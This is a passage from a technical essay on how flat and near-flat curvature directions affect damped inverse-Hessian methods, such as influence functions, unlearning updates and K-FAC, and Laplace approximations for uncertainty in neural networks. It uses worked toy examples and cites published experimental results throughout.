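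Defenders of the theory answered earlier versions of this objection by saying that whether a limit describes a network trained on a given amount of data is an empirical question. They also pointed out that the theory covers nearly optimal weights as well as optimal ones, and that more degenerate minima have more of these nearly optimal weights nearby. Vaintrob replies to this kind of argument by separating the measurements from the explanation. Vaintrob praises experiments with the estimated coefficient, but argues that they measure a physical quantity similar to heat capacity, which is meaningful at any amount of data and doesn't require a singularity.

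The theory may also not apply to trained networks because it describes Bayesian sampling, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of stochastic gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material and find that degeneracies strongly affect it. Under reasonable settings, if the process settles into a local steady state, the resulting distribution of weights is effectively a tempered Bayesian posterior, in which the data count for more or less than usual. This supports applying the theory to trained networks but does not settle the question of finite data.

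Even if Vaintrob is right that most of the small curvatures are not exactly zero, this does little to help tools that invert the Hessian. The inverse then exists, but the directions it magnifies most are those whose curvature is hardest to measure. For the 70-billion-weight model, an error of 0.01 in a curvature of 0.000001 could change the curvature's sign and so reverse the step along that direction.

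## What does damping do to the answer?

Damping makes the inverse much less sensitive to errors in small curvatures. With γ = 1, an error of 0.01 in a curvature of 0.000001 changes the step along that direction by about 1% instead of reversing it. But the length of that step now depends almost entirely on γ. For a gradient component of 1, it is 1 instead of 1,000,000.

### A filter on the curvatures

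Let C be the curvature matrix that a tool inverts, with eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors v of length 1, and let g be the gradient that the tool multiplies by the inverse. Adding γ to every eigenvalue leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so the damped answer is a sum over the same axes:

(C + γI)⁻¹g = Σ [(v·g)/(λ + γ)] v.

Without damping, the component along v would be (v·g)/λ. Damping therefore multiplies each component by

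λ/(λ + γ).

This factor is close to 1 if λ is much larger than γ, exactly ½ if they are equal, and about λ/γ if λ is much smaller. If λ is zero, the undamped component does not exist, and the damped component is (v·g)/γ. The table shows the steps for a gradient that has a component of 1 along each of four axes.

| Curvature | Undamped step | Pseudo-inverse | γ = 0.01 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
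| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 1 |
| 0 | undefined | 0 | 100 | 1 |

At γ = 0.01, the longest step is along the flat direction, where the curvature does not determine the step length. As γ shrinks further, the smallest eigenvalues increasingly dominate the answer. At γ = 1, the three flatter directions get nearly the same step. When γ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the answer is close to g/γ, an ordinary gradient step with learning rate 1/γ. *A Theoretical Framework for Target Propagation* (2020) describes damping as an interpolation between a Gauss–Newton step and a very small gradient step.

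*A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning* (2020) trained an image classifier with the K-FAC optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001. Training quickly diverged with damping of 0.01 or 0.03, but converged slowly to a reasonable test error with damping of 0.1. Along flat directions, these three settings amount to gradient descent with learning rates of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 respectively.

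*Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) derives a similar filter for damped K-FAC in a model of matrix factorization. A component with target size μ converges at a rate proportional to μᵖ/(μᵖ + γ), where p depends on the number of layers. Large components converge at the curvature-corrected rate, and small ones at the rate of plain gradient descent.

The damped step is also the exact solution to a slightly different problem. Add a penalty on the length of the step Δ to the local quadratic model:

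g·Δ + ½ΔᵀCΔ + ½γ‖Δ‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (C + γI)Δ = −g. The penalty is on distance from the trained weights, whereas weight decay pulls the weights toward zero and has already shaped them during training. The influence scores in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) approximate the response of a training problem that includes this penalty, so they describe a network that stays near its trained weights.

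*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) gives a third description of the damped step, as the best step under the quadratic model within a sphere around the current weights. For the gradient in the table, the sphere's radius is about 135 at γ = 0.01 and 1.7 at γ = 1. Choosing γ therefore means choosing how far to trust the quadratic model. But the radius also depends on the gradient, so the same γ allows a longer move for a larger deletion request.

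Taking only a few gradient steps also acts as a filter. In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) estimate influence by slightly changing an example's weight in the loss and running T steps of gradient descent. With learning rate η, the filter factor is 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. Along a flat direction, the steps add up to ηT times the gradient, as if γ were 1/(ηT). On a small network trained on MNIST digits with η = 0.03, accuracy rose sharply up to about 200 steps, where ηT = 6 and the equivalent γ ≈ 0.17, and then levelled off. Ma and Nyarko also add explicit damping, because negative curvatures would otherwise make the steps grow exponentially.

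Negative curvatures cause problems for damped inverses too. With γ = 0.01, a curvature of −0.0099 becomes 0.0001, so the damping itself creates a step of 10,000. To avoid this, γ must be well above the size of the most negative eigenvalue. For the 70-billion-weight Llama model in Granziol's Wikitext measurement, γ would have to exceed 82,000, which would shrink even the component along the direction of greatest positive curvature to about a fifth of its undamped size. This is one reason to damp the Gauss–Newton matrix instead, since any positive γ makes it invertible.

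### The effective number of parameters

Adding up the filter factors gives the effective number of parameters,

N(γ) = Σ λ/(λ + γ).

For the four curvatures in the table, N(γ) is about 2 at γ = 0.01 and about 1 at γ = 1. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) credits this measure to David MacKay's 1992 work and uses it to count the directions the data have determined. For a quadratic loss, the sampling estimate of the learning coefficient is half of N(γ), with γ = κ·log(n)/n.

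Maddox and colleagues computed N for image classifiers of increasing width. The test loss fell, rose and fell again as the networks grew. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data almost perfectly, N followed the test loss, even though it was calculated from training data alone. Wider networks had more weights but a lower N. Moving the weights along low-curvature directions barely changed predictions on training or test images.

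*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a version of N for penalties that differ between weights. If a matrix A replaces γI, the effective number is the trace of (C + A)⁻¹C.

Maddox and colleagues compute only the largest eigenvalues, reasoning that those near zero add little to the sum, but many small eigenvalues can together add a lot. For example, a billion eigenvalues of 0.000001 would add about 100,000 to N at γ = 0.01.

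### Zeros that do no harm

The pseudo-inverse takes no step along directions of zero curvature, but its step can be very large where curvature is tiny, whereas damping treats the two cases similarly. Bui and colleagues compare the lengths of the two steps. The squared length of the pseudo-inverse step is the sum of (v·g)²/λ² over the non-zero eigenvalues. Damping replaces λ with λ + γ and adds (v·g)²/γ² for every zero eigenvalue. In the table, the pseudo-inverse step has length 1,000, and almost all of that comes from the direction with curvature 0.001.

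As γ shrinks to zero, the damped answer approaches the pseudo-inverse answer only if the gradient has no component along the exactly flat directions. For the Gauss–Newton matrix, training gradients satisfy this condition automatically.

To see why, let v be a direction in which the Gauss–Newton matrix has zero curvature. That curvature is the sum, over the training examples, of (Jv)ᵀM(Jv), where J holds the derivatives of the outputs and M the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. No term can be negative, so every term is zero. With squared error, M is the identity, so Jv = 0 and a small move along v changes no training output to first order. With cross-entropy, the move may add the same number to all of an example's scores, but this leaves the probabilities unchanged. In both cases the loss on every training example has zero slope along v, so the damped step along v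 is 0/γ = 0. The table's component of 1 along the flat direction could not have come from the loss on the training data.

Small positive curvatures are more dangerous than zero curvatures. Suppose the loss is squared error, C is the average over the training data, and the root-mean-square error is 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average training gradient has a component of at most √λ along a direction with curvature λ. For λ = 0.000001, the component can be as large as 0.001, so the undamped step can be as large as 1,000. With γ = 0.01, the same component gives a step of about 0.1, and the step along any one direction is at most 1/(2√γ) = 5.

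The exact Hessian does not have this protection, because its error-dependent term can cancel the Gauss–Newton curvature. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1/√3, the Hessian has zero curvature along the direction (1,1), and the gradient lies along that direction with length 0.54. With γ = 0.01, the damped Hessian gives a step of length 54, although the nearest minimum, at (1,1), is 0.6 away. The Gauss–Newton curvature along the same direction is ⅔, so its damped step has length 0.8.

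### Zeros that do harm

The protection covers only the data used to compute the matrix. For example, we could train a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and squared error on two examples, with inputs (1,0) and (0,1) and target 1 for both. Only the second example constrains w₂. If we forget that example, the retain set contains only the first, so its Gauss–Newton matrix has a zero eigenvalue along w₂.

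Suppose training stopped at w₂ = 0.99, where the forgotten example's gradient along w₂ is −0.01. An influence-style update, which adds the damped inverse times this gradient to the weights, changes w₂ by −1 at γ = 0.01 and by −10 at γ = 0.001. An update based on the retain set's gradient has no component along w₂, so w₂ stays at 0.99 and the model keeps everything it learned from the forgotten example.

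Weight decay makes the right answer well defined, but damping can keep a Newton step from reaching it. With a penalty of ½·0.0005·(w₁² + w₂²), retraining on the first example alone would bring w₂ to 0. An undamped Newton step also gets there, because the penalty supplies both the gradient and the curvature along w₂. With damping γ = 0.01, the step is stable but covers only 0.0005/0.0105 of the distance, about 5%, so the forgotten example still determines most of w₂.

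A new query can also make the answer depend on γ. If the model has trained only on the input (1,0), its output for (0,1) has a gradient entirely along the flat direction. A damped inverse gives this output a variance of 1/γ, which is 100 at γ = 0.01 and 1 at γ = 1. This variance comes entirely from γ, which acts as a Bayesian prior on w₂, and not from the data. An influence score for the same query stays finite because it also multiplies by a training example's gradient, which has no component along w₂. That protection is lost when estimating the effect of adding (0,1) as a new training example.

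### Dependence on the scale of the weights

In the two-weight network, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalue is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. If the target output rises slightly, the pseudo-inverse correctly predicts at both points that the retrained output will rise by the same amount. With damping γ = 1, the predicted rise is 67% of the true one at (1, 1) and 99% at (10, 0.1).

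In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) prove the general point for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. At any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, rescaling the layers can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the function. They were challenging the idea that flat minima explain why networks generalise, but the result applies equally to a fixed γ. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare effective numbers of parameters only between models with the same parameterisation.

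*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that rescaling the weights changes the model unless you also rescale the regularisation coefficients. One way to do this automatically is to add γ times the diagonal of C instead of γI. *Improvements to the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm for nonlinear least-squares minimization* (2012) traces the γI version to Levenberg and names the diagonal scaling after Marquardt. With diagonal damping and γ = 1, the two-weight network gives 67% at both points.

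Diagonal damping can leave the matrix singular, because a weight that affects no output, such as one feeding a dead ReLU unit, has a zero on the diagonal and so gets no damping. The 2012 paper recommends a minimum value for each damping term as a compromise, although this brings back some dependence on scale.

The same problem can occur between layers of a single network. *Fast Deep Hedging with Second-Order Optimization* (2024) found that the largest eigenvalues differed in magnitude from layer to layer at the end of training, so a γ that is negligible in one layer can dominate in another. The paper treats each layer's block as a covariance estimate and shrinks the blocks separately.

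The effect of a fixed γ depends on the scale of the loss, because doubling the loss doubles every eigenvalue but doesn't change γ. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) had to divide one method's damping by the size of the dataset before comparing it with another's. With 50,000 examples, a γ of 500 for a summed loss is equivalent to 0.01 for an averaged one.

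### How to choose γ

Many tools come with a fixed default for damping. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the defaults for common attribution methods. Three ways of computing the same influence function use defaults of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.01, so the largest possible multiplier for a flat direction ranges from 100 to 100,000. The smallest default is for a version that inverts only the last layer's Hessian. TRAK, a related method that first projects gradients into a lower-dimensional space, uses no damping by default.

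The defaults have a large effect on accuracy. Wang and colleagues retrained 50 models on random subsets of the data and measured the rank correlation between the summed influence scores and the models' outputs. For one version of the influence function, raising γ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled this correlation. They also explain the puzzling earlier finding that TRAK became less accurate with more projection dimensions. The extra dimensions bring the matrix closer to singular, and with γ tuned, adding dimensions improved accuracy.

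Over a narrower range, γ may matter less. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied γ from 0.005 to 0.1 for a two-layer network on two image datasets. Accuracy hardly changed for two of its four influence formulas and was somewhat less stable for the other two.

Setting γ to a fraction of the mean eigenvalue removes the dependence on the units of the loss, but the mean depends on the number of flat directions. For the four curvatures in the table, a tenth of the mean would be about 0.25. Adding 996 dead weights would reduce this to about 0.001 without changing the network's function. Wang and colleagues tested a similar rule that sets γ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues. No single quantile worked well across their six combinations of data, model and projection size.

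The alternative is to try several damping values and keep the best. In continual learning, where a model learns one task after another, this takes little enough compute to be practical. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) uses a dimensionless damping relative to each task. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 improved validation performance by 0.0263 on an image benchmark and by 0.0007 on a language benchmark, in a single run of each. For influence functions, each comparison requires retraining many models, which influence functions are meant to avoid.

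Wang and colleagues propose a substitute that needs no retraining. For a query gradient q and the empirical Fisher F, they compute

tₖ = qᵀ(F + γI)⁻ᵏFq for k = 1, 2 and 3,

and then choose the γ for which t₂/√(t₁t₃), averaged over queries, is closest to 0.5. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 when the damped eigenvalues are equal in all the directions that contribute, as they nearly are at very large γ. A value of 0.5 therefore rules out a γ so large that the answer is just a scaled gradient. The threshold itself comes from experiments, and 0.4 or 0.6 works about as well. The chosen γ was much better than no damping and often close to the best value. Under technical assumptions that do not always hold, they also prove that increasing γ from zero at first improves accuracy.

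Bayesian methods choose the γ that maximises the probability of the training data, called the marginal likelihood or evidence. For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the best value satisfies γ‖w\*‖² = N(γ), where N(γ) is computed from C, the Hessian of the total negative log-likelihood. This rule suits weight decay, where ‖w\*‖ measures how far the data have moved the weights from the prior's centre. It does not directly give a value for a penalty centred on the trained weights, because their distance from that centre is zero.

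Optimisers can adjust γ by comparing each step's predicted and actual improvement. According to the 2015 K-FAC paper, errors in the K-FAC approximation force γ to stay so large that it outweighs small eigenvalues that belong to important directions. The paper's remedy is to compute a damped K-FAC step and then correct its length using the exact Fisher matrix. Bui and colleagues use a cubic penalty, which makes γ proportional to the length of the step.

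### Curvature from small batches

Tools often compute C on a small random batch of the training data, which distorts the eigenvalues that γ is meant to correct. Suppose half of the data gives curvature 1 along the first axis and 0 along the second, and the other half gives the reverse. Over the full dataset, both curvatures are ½, so at γ = 0.01 the damped inverse multiplies a gradient by about 2 along either axis. A batch of one example has curvature 1 along one axis and 0 along the other, so the multipliers are about 1 and 100. Averaging C over many such batches gives the full-data matrix, but the average multiplier along each axis is about 50 instead of 2.

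*Fundamental Bias in Inverting Random Sampling Matrices with Application to Sub-sampled Newton* (Niu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) analyses this bias and derives corrections for random sampling. In a classical case, m random Gaussian combinations of the data replace the full data, and the undamped inverse for d weights is on average too large by a factor of m/(m − d − 1). For 1,000 weights, this factor is about 2 with 2,000 combinations and 11 with 1,101. With damping, the number of samples needed to guarantee a good approximation to the matrix grows with the effective number of parameters instead of the number of weights. A larger γ lowers the effective number of parameters, so fewer samples are needed to estimate C well.

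Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, measured the distortion in a trained image classifier. In the steepest directions of a 512-image batch, the curvature on that batch was about ten times the curvature on the full training set. Different batches had similar eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, so a direction that was extreme for one batch was less extreme for the others. For the same reason, a batch's flattest directions are usually less flat on the full data. With 100 classes, the Gauss–Newton matrix for a batch of 512 images also has at most 50,688 non-zero eigenvalues, regardless of how many the full dataset would give.

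Tatzel and colleagues' fix takes the directions from one batch and measures the curvature along them on another. They tested it on an iterative approximation to the Newton step, without damping. Runs with a single batch of 1,024 images improved quickly and then diverged, while runs with two batches of 512 remained stable. They conclude that the wrong step lengths caused the divergence, not the lack of damping.

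The bias also affects the choice of γ. In a Laplace approximation, the prior precision acts as γ. On CIFAR-10, the single-batch version performed best with a much larger prior precision than the version that used all 40,000 training images. The two-batch version closely matched the full-data results across the whole range tested. A γ tuned on one small batch may therefore mostly compensate for sampling error, and would be too large for a better estimate of the same matrix.

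## What uncertainty does a Laplace approximation report in a flat valley?

In a Laplace approximation, the damping constant comes from the prior precision δ, the inverse of the variance that the user assumes for each weight before seeing any data. The training data don't change this variance along a flat direction, so the approximation reports a variance of 1/δ there, however many examples the network was trained on.

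### From the posterior to a Gaussian

Suppose every weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/δ. After n training examples with average loss L, Bayes' rule gives the weights a probability density, the posterior, proportional to

exp(−nL(w) − ½δ‖w‖²).

Let w\* be the weights that maximise it. The exponent has zero gradient there, so its second-order expansion is a constant minus

½ (w − w\*)ᵀ(nH + δI)(w − w\*),

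where H is the Hessian of L at w\*. A Gaussian with mean w\* and covariance (nH + δI)⁻¹ has exactly this exponent. Along an eigenvector with curvature h, its variance is 1/(nh + δ). For the averaged loss, the prior therefore acts as damping with γ = δ/n.

The two-weight network also illustrates this with 10,000 training examples that all have the input 1. Their labels average 1 and have Gaussian noise with unit variance, so the average loss is ½(ab − 1)² plus a constant. Practitioners often choose δ after training, so this example keeps the weights at (1,1), where the plain loss has a minimum. With δ = 1, the Laplace approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.007 along the steep direction and 1 along the flat one. A million examples would reduce the first to 0.0007 and leave the second at 1.

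### Sampled weights leave the valley

The direct way to get predictive uncertainty is to run the network with many sets of weights drawn from the Gaussian. In the example, a draw at distance t along the flat direction outputs about 1 − t²/2. With δ = 1, these outputs average 0.5 instead of 1. Their average excess loss is 0.375, while the local quadratic model predicts 0.00005. A network that always outputs zero has an excess loss of 0.5, which is not much worse than the sampled networks.

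The exact posterior lies along the curve ab = 1, so a and b vary widely but their product has a standard deviation of only about 0.01. With more data, the Laplace approximation differs more from the exact posterior, because the valley gets narrower while the Gaussian stays just as long. To keep the excess loss from the flat direction below that from the steep one, the prior precision δ must be at least 87 with 10,000 examples and 870 with a million. But under a prior with δ = 87, weights are typically within about 0.1 of zero, and the trained weights are 1.

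The damage also depends on where in the valley training stopped. At (10, 0.1) the network computes the same function as at (1, 1), but the valley bends less sharply there, so with δ = 1 the sampled outputs average 0.99, compared with 0.5 at (1, 1).

In a large network, a draw moves along every flat direction at once. With k flat directions, it typically lands about √(k/δ) from the trained weights, which is 200 for 40,000 flat directions and δ = 1. In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues sampled from the Laplace approximation for a 44,000-weight network trained on MNIST digits. Averaging the sampled networks' predictions gave 14.6% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. On the clothing images of FashionMNIST, accuracy was 9.8%. For a 270,000-weight network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 71.7%, but only because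 they used a large prior precision δ to get meaningful samples. They note that a large δ also shrinks the predictive uncertainty to almost zero, which defeats the purpose of the method.

### Why linearized predictions do better

Linearized Laplace uses the same Gaussian but replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the trained weights,

f(w\*) + J(w − w\*),

where J again holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The output then has variance JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the weights. In the example J is (1,1), which is perpendicular to the flat direction, so the variance of 1/δ has no effect on the output. What remains is 2/(2n + δ), or a standard deviation of 0.01, as under the exact posterior.

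In Roy and colleagues' experiments, linearization raised accuracy from 14.6% to 92.6% on MNIST, from 9.8% to 86.2% on FashionMNIST and from 71.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right class, fell from 3.81 to 0.31. Giving every digit the same probability would score 2.30, which is better than the sampled version's 3.81.

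Linearizing the network improves a Laplace approximation's predictions, which seems odd because it adds a second approximation. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer argued in 2021 that practitioners already linearize the network implicitly when they replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. This matrix is the exact Hessian of the linearized network, so they argued that the predictions should come from that network too. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) traces linearization to MacKay's work of 1992.

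Roy and colleagues add a geometric explanation. They split each draw into a part along the eigenvectors of the Gauss–Newton matrix with zero eigenvalues and a part along the others. The prior alone determines the distribution of the first part. This part doesn't change the linearized network's predictions on the training data, but it does change the actual network's, because the draw follows a straight line while the set of weights with equal outputs is curved.

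If this explanation is right, the sampled version should underfit less when there are fewer flat directions. Roy and colleagues tested this by adding training data while keeping the number of weights fixed, which raises the rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix and so reduces the number of flat directions. The sampled version did underfit less. More data could not remove the flat direction in the two-weight network, because the architecture causes it.

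Sampling can also do poorly when no direction is exactly flat. Bergamin and colleagues point to earlier findings that this happens in regression even when a tuned prior keeps the matrix from being especially ill-conditioned. Sampling does poorly once the variance along a direction is large enough that typical draws go beyond the range where the quadratic model holds.

### Changing the matrix or fixing some weights

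Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix removes negative curvatures but not zero eigenvalues, and can widen the Gaussian. If the two-weight network trains with the penalty that matches its prior, the loss itself has a small curvature along the flat direction, and the exact Hessian gives a variance of 1/(2δ). The Gauss–Newton matrix omits that curvature and gives a variance of 1/δ.

A diagonal Laplace approximation is cruder but can do better. The diagonal of the Hessian at (1,1) is (1,1), because the loss curves when either weight changes alone. Each weight therefore gets a variance of 1/(n + δ), and draws stay near the valley floor. However, the output variance is twice as large as it should be, because the approximation drops the correlation that makes the two weights' errors partly cancel.

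Subnetwork Laplace fixes most weights at their trained values and puts the Gaussian over the rest. If b stays at 1, the loss in a is a bowl with curvature 1, and the output variance is 1/(n + δ), which is almost exactly right. Fixing b does no harm here because a alone can produce every function that the pair can. In a larger network, some of the fixed weights may affect predictions on new inputs, and the approximation then ignores the uncertainty in those weights.

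The most common choice is to treat only the last layer's weights as random. According to Bergamin and colleagues, this was the only version in 2023 that could compete with ensembles, which train several networks separately and compare their answers. The output scores are linear in the last layer's weights, so sampled and linearized predictions should agree. The directions that the data don't constrain are straight, so a draw that follows one stays in the valley.

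Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, compared the versions on a small regression problem, fitting a network with 50 hidden units per layer to noisy samples of a sine wave. With the whole network random and δ chosen by a grid search on the model evidence, the negative log-likelihood was 0.85 for linearized predictions and 4.30 for sampled ones. With only the last layer random it was 1.53 and 1.83, and for the diagonal approximation 0.77 and 1.02. The gap therefore shrank from 3.45 to 0.30 or less in the two versions that avoid sampling far along flat directions. When they also tuned the assumed noise in the labels, the last-layer version improved to 0.48 and 0.55, but the sampled full-network version was still at 4.36. They present the comparison as a demonstration of their software, not as a benchmark, and a single toy problem can't rank the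 methods.

A last-layer approximation can underestimate uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, because its variance depends on an input only through the features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, both get the same variance.

For language models, a natural subset is the weights trained during fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each a product BA of two thin matrices. Laplace-LoRA, a method from 2023, puts the Gaussian over these thin matrices alone. This greatly reduces the number of flat directions but does not remove them all. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a product of rank 8, the thin matrices have 65,536 weights. The product BA has the same symmetry as the query and key matrices of an attention head, so 8² = 64 directions are exactly flat.

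Many more directions can be nearly flat. Fine-tuning usually starts with B at zero, where changing A has no effect on the output. The Gauss–Newton curvature along A's weights grows with the square of B, so if fine-tuning moves B only slightly, δ determines most of A's variance. This variance barely affects linearized predictions, because the output barely changes with A. It does affect sampled predictions, because each draw perturbs both matrices and so adds the product of their errors to the product of the matrices.

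### Following the valley floor

Instead of changing the predictions, Bergamin and colleagues bend the draws. They treat the graph of the training loss as a curved surface over the space of weights. A draw from the ordinary Laplace approximation supplies a starting direction and speed, and the new weights are where a particle lands after travelling for one unit of time along the straightest possible path on the surface. The path c(t) obeys

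c″ = −∇L · (c′ᵀHc′) / (1 + ‖∇L‖²),

where L is here the total training loss including the penalty from the prior, and ∇L and H are its gradient and Hessian at the current point. On the floor of the valley the gradient is zero and the path runs straight. Once the path starts to climb the wall, the curvature along it is positive and the acceleration points downhill, back toward the floor.

The tests of this Riemannian Laplace approximation used small convolutional networks trained on 5,000 images, with 25 draws per prediction and δ chosen by maximising the model evidence. The table gives averages over three runs on 8,000 test images. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the network's confidence and its accuracy.

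| Method | MNIST accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | FashionMNIST accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 95.0% | 0.167 | 1.1 | 79.9% | 0.541 | 1.7 |
| Sampled Laplace | 88.7% | 0.871 | 42.1 | 74.9% | 1.026 | 31.6 |
| Linearized Laplace | 94.9% | 0.204 | 6.3 | 79.9% | 0.549 | 3.2 |
| Riemannian Laplace | 96.7% | 0.115 | 2.5 | 83.3% | 0.472 | 3.1 |

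Bending the draws repairs most of the damage from sampling and even improves on the trained network's accuracy. It also makes the choice of δ less critical. On a two-dimensional classification problem, sampled Laplace scored 59.5% with a tuned prior and 48.9% without tuning, while the Riemannian version scored 87.6% and 87.1%. But δ still sets how far a draw travels along the valley, and Bergamin and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when the Hessian is extremely degenerate, because the starting speeds become huge. Each draw also requires solving a differential equation, which takes more computation as the number of examples and weights grows, so they kept the networks small.

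Sampling from the Laplace Gaussian amounts to taking one large random step from the trained weights, with a covariance computed once. Roy and colleagues' Laplace diffusion instead takes many small random steps. It recomputes the Gauss–Newton matrix after each one and moves only in directions where that matrix has nonzero curvature. In the two-weight network, it would move back and forth across the valley but never along it.

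The diffusion reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST, 90.6% on FashionMNIST and 90.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.6%, 86.2% and 86.3% for linearized Laplace. Its negative log-likelihood was also lower, at 0.042 versus 0.306 on MNIST and 0.345 versus 0.614 on CIFAR-10. The reported value for FashionMNIST, 0.001, can't be right, because a classifier that is wrong on 9.4% of images gives the right class a probability of at most ½ on each of them, so its negative log-likelihood must be at least 0.065. All methods used the same prior precision δ, so the comparison does not show how well each would do with its own best value.

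Because the diffusion leaves out the flat directions, it can miss uncertainty on new inputs. In the earlier model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained only on the input (1,0), it would never move w₂. It would therefore report zero uncertainty about the input (0,1), on which the model has no information. Roy and colleagues describe a complementary diffusion that moves only among weights with identical outputs on the training data. They prove that its variance is zero on the training inputs and positive on a new input if some of those weights give different outputs there. A user would want that variance on unfamiliar inputs, but its size again comes from the prior.

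### The price of a weight in the model evidence

The same Gaussian also gives an estimate of the model evidence, which researchers use to compare models and to choose δ. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, describes the evidence as the average likelihood of the data over weights drawn from the prior. A model gets low evidence if it fits badly, or if only a tiny share of its prior weights fits well. Integrating the Gaussian gives

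log evidence ≈ −nL(w\*) + log p(w\*) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det(nH + δI),

where p is the prior density and d the number of weights.

If H is invertible and n is large, the last term is about −(d/2) log n plus a constant, so the penalty per weight is ½ log n. Singular learning theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient. For the two-weight network, d/2 is 1 and the learning coefficient is ½, so with 10,000 examples the penalty is 4.6 instead of 9.2. This difference of 4.6 corresponds to a factor of 100 in the evidence, and it grows with n. Someone who counts weights would therefore reject the two-weight network too readily in favour of a one-weight network, although both can represent the same functions.

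Using the actual determinant avoids this error at (1,1). The determinant there is (2n + δ)δ, so only the steep direction contributes a factor of n. With δ = 1, the formula gives an evidence of 0.0026 times the likelihood of the best fit. The exact integral gives 0.0034, half of which comes from the mirror-image valley where both weights are negative. Replacing the determinant in the formula with n², as if both directions had curvature 1, would give 0.00004.

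At a more degenerate minimum, the determinant errs in the opposite direction. If the labels average 0, the prior pulls the weights to the centre of the cross of minima, where the Hessian is zero. The Laplace formula then applies no penalty and gives a ratio of 1 for any n, as if every set of weights fitted perfectly. The exact ratio is 0.043 with 10,000 examples and 0.006 with a million.

Mattei warns that the prior's influence on the evidence does not necessarily fade as data accumulate, unlike its influence on ordinary estimates. Very diffuse priors lead to choosing the simplest model regardless of the data. In the valley at (1,1), lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 divides the Laplace evidence by about 10, although the fit and the linearized predictions hardly change.

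The same dependence makes it possible to tune δ by maximising the evidence. At (1,1), the Laplace evidence is proportional to √δ·e^(−δ) for large n, which is highest at δ = ½. This value gives a sensible prior for weights of size 1, and the linearized output still has the right standard deviation of 0.01. But the sampled outputs now average 1 − 1/(2δ) = 0, and their excess loss is three times that of a network that always outputs zero. Maximising the evidence doesn't protect against bad samples because the evidence is computed from the quadratic model, without running the network at the sampled weights.

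### Does a tuned prior give calibrated predictions?

Defenders of linearized Laplace can grant that the original derivation fails but argue that, with squared error, the Gaussian is the exact posterior of a linear model whose inputs are the network's derivatives. A linear model's flat directions are straight, and its posterior needs no isolated minimum as long as δ is positive. On this view, the linear model's uncertainty only needs to be useful for the network, and δ can be tuned until it is. Weber and colleagues' software can tune δ by maximising the evidence or by directly optimising a measure such as calibration error.

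Some of Bergamin and colleagues' results support this. With δ tuned by the evidence, linearized Laplace had a lower negative log-likelihood than the trained network on five of six small classification datasets. On a radar dataset, it reduced the score from 1.03 to 0.50. Giving both classes equal probability would score 0.69 on that two-class problem, so the trained network must have been confidently wrong on some examples. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, where the trained networks were already well calibrated, the same method increased calibration error from 1.1 to 6.3 points and from 1.7 to 3.2 points, respectively.

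In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) find the same pattern in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model is a two-layer binary classifier with fixed random weights in the first layer and trained weights in the second. They derive how often a prediction made with 75% confidence is correct as the numbers of examples, input dimensions and weights go to infinity in fixed proportions.

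In this model, the Laplace approximation never changes the classifier's chosen class and always lowers its confidence. This improves calibration when weak regularisation has left the classifier overconfident, but worsens it when the regularisation was tuned to minimise test loss, because the classifier is then already close to calibrated. In another setting, Laplace predictions were underconfident even with almost no regularisation. Clarté and colleagues conclude that the method is an unreliable way to control calibration. They derived their formula for the inverse Hessian heuristically, so this part of the analysis is less certain than the rest.

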